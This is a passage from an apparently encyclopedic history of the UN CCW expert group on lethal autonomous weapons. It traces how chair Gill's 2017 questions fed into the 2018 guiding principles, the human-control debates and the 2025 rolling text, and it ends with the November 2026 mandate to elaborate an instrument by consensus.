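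The third conclusion was that the group's work should not hamper civilian research or access to its results. It is the conclusion closest to Gill's approach, which gave civilian technology an unusually large place, though Iraq, Algeria and other supporters of a ban also wanted to protect peaceful uses. Both drafts had contained a related statement that civilian industry was driving the technology. Industry's role was one of Gill's reasons for inviting outside experts. According to Acheson's *These are the droids we're looking for* (2017), Egypt pointed out that armed forces drive the technology as well, and opponents eventually had the statement removed.

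None of these conclusions answers Gill's questions about the threshold for force or about asymmetric and covert force. All that remained of the paper's military heading was a general reference to military applications. China had wanted the draft to refer to "humanitarian implications" instead. Evans lists a review of potential military applications among the topics for April 2018.

The most heavily negotiated passage, Wareham writes, set three areas of work for 2018:

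- the characterisation of the systems under consideration, to promote a common understanding of concepts and characteristics
- human-machine interaction in the development, deployment and use of the technology
- possible options for dealing with the humanitarian and security challenges, "without prejudging policy outcomes"

The topic of characterisation came from the 2016 mandate and from the many delegations that wanted a working definition. Davis and Verbruggen write that Gill had steered the group away from definitions to avoid the deadlock of earlier meetings. The phrase about a common understanding of concepts does match what he had said he wanted from the first year.

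On Thursday, nine states and the ICRC asked for work on human control or human-machine interaction. Gill chose neutral language to avoid favouring any of the rival terms, but Brazil complained that even "human involvement" in his draft prejudged the matter.

The work on options falls outside the paper's three headings. Switzerland, supported by Austria, Brazil and others, proposed that the group continue to discuss "possible pathways", and Egypt asked the group to use the mandate's word, "options". The proposal was not Gill's, but its timing suited him because he had always meant policy to come after a first stage of study.

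Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan wanted the report to refer to the subjects that states had listed in 2016. Pakistan feared that the subjects selected for the conclusions would displace the rest of the list. Gill answered that the group was extending its mandate, not renegotiating it. Acheson records no similar request to carry forward the questions in Gill's paper.

### The chair's summary and the mandate for 2018

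Gill's summary is an annex to the report and not part of the agreed conclusions. Mexico and Pakistan had asked for a statement that he issued it under his own authority, and he wanted delegations to read it before they decided. Davis and Verbruggen report that in the summary he attributed the failure to agree on a working definition to disputes over whether to include weapons already in service, defensive weapons and semi-autonomous ones. He also regretted the long gap before the session. According to the United Nations, the CCW's parties met the following week and "noted" the report as a whole but "welcomed" only its conclusions and recommendations.

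Most states complained on Friday that the draft report lacked ambition and urgency. Gill said that from a national perspective he shared their disappointment, but that the disappointment could sharpen the next year's discussion, when the group could take up policy. He had little room to offer more, because China, Japan, Latvia, Russia, South Korea and the United States had made clear on Thursday that they did not yet want concrete results, and any one of them could have blocked a stronger text. He had more control over the format of the week, and twelve states, including Austria, Brazil and Switzerland, asked the group to turn from expert panels to action and policy.

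On 24 November the parties gave the group ten more days in 2018 under the same mandate, with Gill again as chair. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had wanted at least four weeks and called 2017 a "lost year". In December the CCW's officeholders for 2018 moved the first meeting forward to February, but in January Gill announced it would run from 9 to 13 April after all.

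## What later sessions kept and dropped, 2018 to 2026

When the group, still chaired by Gill, reconvened on 9 April 2018, his three headings were no longer on the agenda. The GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the four items delegates discussed instead: characterisation of the systems, the "human element in the use of lethal force" (including human-machine interaction), potential military applications, and policy options. Delegates kept these items when they met again from 27 to 31 August.

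The four items came from the conclusions that states negotiated in November 2017, not directly from Gill's paper. The items on characterisation and military applications still covered technology. Law and ethics no longer had their own heading but came up throughout. Military effects received the least attention. Even under the item on military applications, experts mostly discussed what machines could do and how far people could control them. Arms races and a lower threshold for force came up mainly under policy options, in lists of problems that a policy would have to address.

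Gill continued to pose questions in 2018. According to the *Chair's summary of the discussion* (GGE on LAWS, 2018), he asked the April panel which technologies armed forces would deploy first, and whether a complete loss of human control could ever be acceptable or even desirable. He asked delegations whether existing law was flexible enough, whether they needed new law or a politically binding code, or whether the issue had to mature first. He also asked what they could learn from governance by national authorities and industry, which recalls his interest in the law on self-driving cars. None of these questions concerned the threshold for force, or its asymmetric or covert use.

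The policy questions were easier to use than the broad ones of 2017 because each described a position a government could take. The August report sorted proposals in much the same way, into a binding instrument, a political declaration, and further work on applying existing law. It also recorded the view that no new legal measures were necessary. Most of these positions were already familiar from November 2017, so Gill's questions probably organised the debate more than they changed it.

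### Four approaches to characterisation

In 2017 Gill had postponed the discussion of what counts as LAWS. His April 2018 summary contains four ways of approaching it without a legal definition:

- The separative approach sets aside characteristics that have no bearing on the CCW's purposes and collects those that definitely do. Self-steering might go, for example, while the ability to choose a target would stay.
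- The cumulative approach starts with a master list of characteristics, such as physical performance, reliability and subordination to command. Delegates then test each one against technical, legal-humanitarian or political-security criteria.
- The accountability approach avoids levels of autonomy. It looks at which functions and decisions people have handed over to a machine, in what circumstances, and how states and individuals remain accountable.
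- The purpose-oriented and effect-based approach begins with the consequences that states want or want to avoid.

In 2018, delegates discussed an anti-tank artillery weapon. A person selects the target area, and the warhead releases two munitions. Each munition scans a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors, attacks if it detects a target, and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can call off the attack after the release.

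Using the cumulative approach, delegates would list the weapon's sensors, its search area and its lack of an abort function. Using the accountability approach, they would examine whether the person who selected the area could be held responsible for whatever the munitions hit. In an effect-based assessment, they would weigh the risk to a civilian lorry in the search area against the weapon's precision, which the presenter said gave it a smaller footprint than a conventional explosive warhead. The weapon had been operational for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states, which made it an awkward example for the delegations that wanted to leave existing systems out of the talks.

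The four approaches probably did not come from the 2017 paper. The April summary does not mention it, and delegates used a compilation of views from the November session and from working papers as reference material. Belgium and the United States had both written papers on the subject.

In August the group came closest to the accountability approach. It noted that technical characteristics alone might not be enough because the technology was changing quickly, and that it needed to focus on the human element. This was a change of emphasis from 2017, when Gill had wanted to start with the technology. Some delegations went further and argued that policy should drive definitions, which reversed his order of concepts first and policy later.

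### Gill's slides on human control

The best evidence of Gill's own influence in 2018 is a set of slides he prepared on human-machine interaction. The "sunrise" slide showed the stages of a weapon's life at which people can exercise control. The April version had four stages: research and development, testing, deployment and command, and use or abort. By August the group was also considering political direction before development and assessment after use.

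The slide let delegations discuss control without first agreeing on a term for it. It also suited governments that did not want to require human approval of each attack, because they could point to control at earlier stages. Gill's summary of the year's discussions includes the view that spreading control across stages does not dilute responsibility. But good design and testing do not guarantee that anyone can stop an attack when civilians enter the area.

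Another slide listed the terms that delegations had used, with four verbs (such as "ensuring"), six qualifiers (such as "meaningful" or "appropriate") and eight nouns (such as "control" or "judgment"). Combining one of each gives 192 possible phrases. The slide continued Gill's 2017 effort to reach a common understanding of such "linguistic framing devices", but it left the choice of phrase open.

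Assessing progress at the end of the April session, Gill said that delegates had some common building blocks whichever policy they chose, and that the human element had become central "regardless of how it is worded". He found these building blocks in the agenda items and did not trace them to his earlier questions.

His use of outside experts also won some approval. States agreed by consensus, in the group's August report, that experts had helped policy discussions keep pace with technology. Nine experts addressed the group in 2018, one of them at both sessions, compared with 25 on the 2017 programme by campaigners' count.

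### The guiding principles

In August 2018 the group affirmed ten "possible guiding principles", without prejudice to later discussions. The table compares each with the themes of the 2017 paper.

| Principle | Closest 2017 theme | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|
| (a) IHL applies fully to all weapons, including potential LAWS | Law | November 2017 conclusions, in nearly the same words |
| (b) People remain responsible for decisions on using weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines | Law | 2016 mandate |
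| (c) States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command | Law | 2016 mandate |
| (d) States must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful | Law | Article 36 of Additional Protocol I |
| (e) States should consider hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation | None clear | 2016 mandate |
| (f) Developers should assess and reduce risks from design to deployment | Technology, loosely | 2018 work on the weapon's life cycle |
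| (g) States should consider using the technology to uphold IHL | Military effects and law, loosely | American paper on humanitarian benefits, April 2018 |
| (h) Policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology | Technology, loosely | April 2018 panel discussion |
| (i) The group's work should not hamper peaceful uses | Civilian technology | November 2017 conclusions |
| (j) The CCW is an appropriate framework | None | The group's existing mandate |

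The four legal principles match a heading of the paper most closely, but they are weak evidence of its influence because each has an older or more authoritative source. Principle (i) is stronger evidence because Gill was interested in civilian technology, though supporters of a ban shared this concern.

Principle (h), against anthropomorphising these weapons, also resembles Gill's November 2017 warning against dramatising the issue. To anthropomorphise a weapon is to describe it as if it had human traits such as intentions, which can make the machine seem responsible for what it does. But the idea need not have been Gill's, because in April 2018 delegates asked whether it was right to speak of machine "decision-making" when software might only be responding to its inputs.

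No principle deals with the threshold for using force or with asymmetric or covert force. The report mentions the threshold only in a list of risks that delegations had raised.

In 2019, the group added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, as the new (c). SIPRI attributes the addition to growing attention to human control. The CCW's parties adopted all eleven principles that November. Gill's slide still had some influence here. Several delegations referred to the stages the group had explored in 2018, according to the GGE on LAWS's *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019).

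Gill's successor also circulated questions, but framed them around international humanitarian law (IHL). One asked whether autonomy is a property of a whole system or of its separate functions. Several delegations answered directly, which most had not done when they discussed Gill's paper in November 2017. The group also considered creating separate legal, military and technological work streams. It could not agree on the details, so it set aside days of its official work for each subject instead. These subjects nearly match Gill's three headings, but the 2019 summary does not link them to his paper. They are also obvious divisions for a group of lawyers, officers and engineers.

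In 2019, several delegations repeated the argument that governments would use force more readily if they risked fewer of their own personnel. The summary also contains the counter-argument that a state may feel less pressure to retaliate if it has lost only machines, so a clash may be less likely to escalate. Both could be true, because the first argument concerns the decision to start using force and the second concerns what happens afterwards.

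### From a paper of questions to a draft text

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave the group a more definite task, to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired the group from 2024 to 2026. During the second session of 2024 he suggested a rolling text, a draft of these elements that he revised as states commented. At a September 2026 meeting he said the text had moved delegations "from political positioning" to legal, military and technological detail, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*).

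The nearest equivalent to Gill's paper from these years is a background paper that In den Bosch submitted in 2025. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists its subject as "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and the critical functions of LAWS. In den Bosch had first put the accompanying questions to delegates in March, asking whether people needed direct control over a weapon or whether indirect control, including control before the weapon selected a target, could be enough in some situations, and what features of the context should determine the appropriate level. Human Rights Watch (2025) responded to these questions in a statement that May.

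Human Rights Watch agreed that control need not be absolute but wanted clearer definitions. It inferred that a "kill switch" counted as direct control and pre-set parameters as indirect. A kill switch is useful only if the operator has time to press it. Parameters set long before an attack lose their value, because a commander has to judge whether civilian harm would be excessive in the circumstances of that attack, which may change quickly. The Netherlands and Brazil had a similar disagreement in 2017 over the wider and inner loops.

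Human Rights Watch was also wary of the question about context. Defenders of cluster munitions had said armies could safely use them against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them later used them repeatedly in towns. The comparison shows how a restriction based on location can fail, though a state that ignored such a restriction might also ignore a rule on human control.

Gill had asked about a whole field before the group had any text to amend. When In den Bosch asked about one disputed concept, delegates already had a draft and could turn their answers into amendments. This made it easier for answers to converge, but it narrowed the discussion. Human Rights Watch complained that both the background paper and the rolling text concentrated on IHL and armed conflict and neglected human rights law, policing, ethics and security. Campaigners had also criticised the omission of human rights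 in 2017. There is no evidence that In den Bosch modelled his paper on Gill's, and chairs had circulated such papers before Gill did.

### What survived in the rolling text

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 deals mostly with human control, IHL and responsibility. It characterises a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system still qualifies if an operator has set the parameters of its targets. The ICRC was already using a similar definition, based on critical functions, in 2017.

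Some sentences can be traced to the documents of Gill's time as chair. The statement that accountability "cannot be transferred to machines" and the advice to consider it across a weapon's "entire life cycle" both come from principle (b). The passage on weapons reviews encourages states to exchange practices while "bearing in mind national security considerations or commercial restrictions on proprietary information", a phrase from the 2018 report. Reused wording is better evidence of influence than a shared theme, but here it shows the influence of texts that states had agreed in 2018, not of the questions from 2017.

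In the rolling text, IHL applies "fully to the development and use of LAWS", without the word "potential" that Gill had defended in November 2017.

The text combines the rival 2017 terms for human control in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In part, this means that states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or equip it to neutralise itself. These limits would help address the ICRC's example of a weapon that searches a wide area unsupervised.

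The text introduces these measures with "should", which makes the standard weaker than it first appears. Human Rights Watch (2026) objected that the draft did not clearly prohibit systems that lack such control. It also objected to the deletion of a requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it. The August 2026 draft report restored requirements of this kind, and the ICRC (2026) connected them with the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

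The group agreed the final elements on 4 September 2026, after more changes, including one from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". According to United Nations transcripts, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye said the phrase created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Reaching Critical Will had reported earlier in the year that In den Bosch moved the concept from the section on existing IHL to the one on obligations specific to LAWS. Türkiye's statement suggests that the move did not settle whether the obligation was new.

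Earlier in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch considered annexing the elements to the group's report, following the model of the guiding principles, which the group had annexed in 2019. He eventually put the elements in the report's conclusions.

Neither the threshold for using force nor the protection of civilian AI appears in the December 2025 text or In den Bosch's outline of the final text. Civilian research remained a concern for some time after 2018. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* describes one chair's summary that would have protected access to both civilian and military research. This concern may have become less important once the group was drafting rules about weapons and their use, since such rules pose little threat to farming or medicine.

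The threshold question probably faded for a different reason. The draft consists mainly of IHL rules and measures to comply with them, and IHL does not govern a government's decision to resort to force. Human Rights Watch noted that states still raised wider security concerns, along with ethics and human rights, at a UN General Assembly meeting in New York in May 2025.

### The mandate of November 2026

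The group recommended to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, that the CCW's parties endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the September agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, but governments disagreed about whether to go further.

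Austria had told the preparatory meeting in September that another mandate for discussion would solve nothing. It wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the elements, though it complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and major changes at the last minute. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to keep to discussion. Britain and China asked for a mandate that could command wide agreement. The United States, like Russia, opposed new binding rules, as Reuters had reported in ThePrint in March.

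Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate one within a year. All 128 parties had to agree, and according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, the attempt failed just before 5 a.m. on Saturday, when an all-night session could not overcome Russian objections.

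The conference instead adopted a mandate for states "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements of one. But it does not commit anyone to negotiating a protocol, and the instrument may have no legal force. The group can continue drafting until 2028 and is to recommend whether the result should be binding, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

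The seven states got a drafting process, but not the treaty mandate or the one-year deadline they had sought. Russia avoided a commitment to binding rules but had to accept more than the discussion forum it had asked for. Because the group works by consensus, Russia can still block a recommendation for a binding instrument in 2028, as Austria can for a non-binding one.
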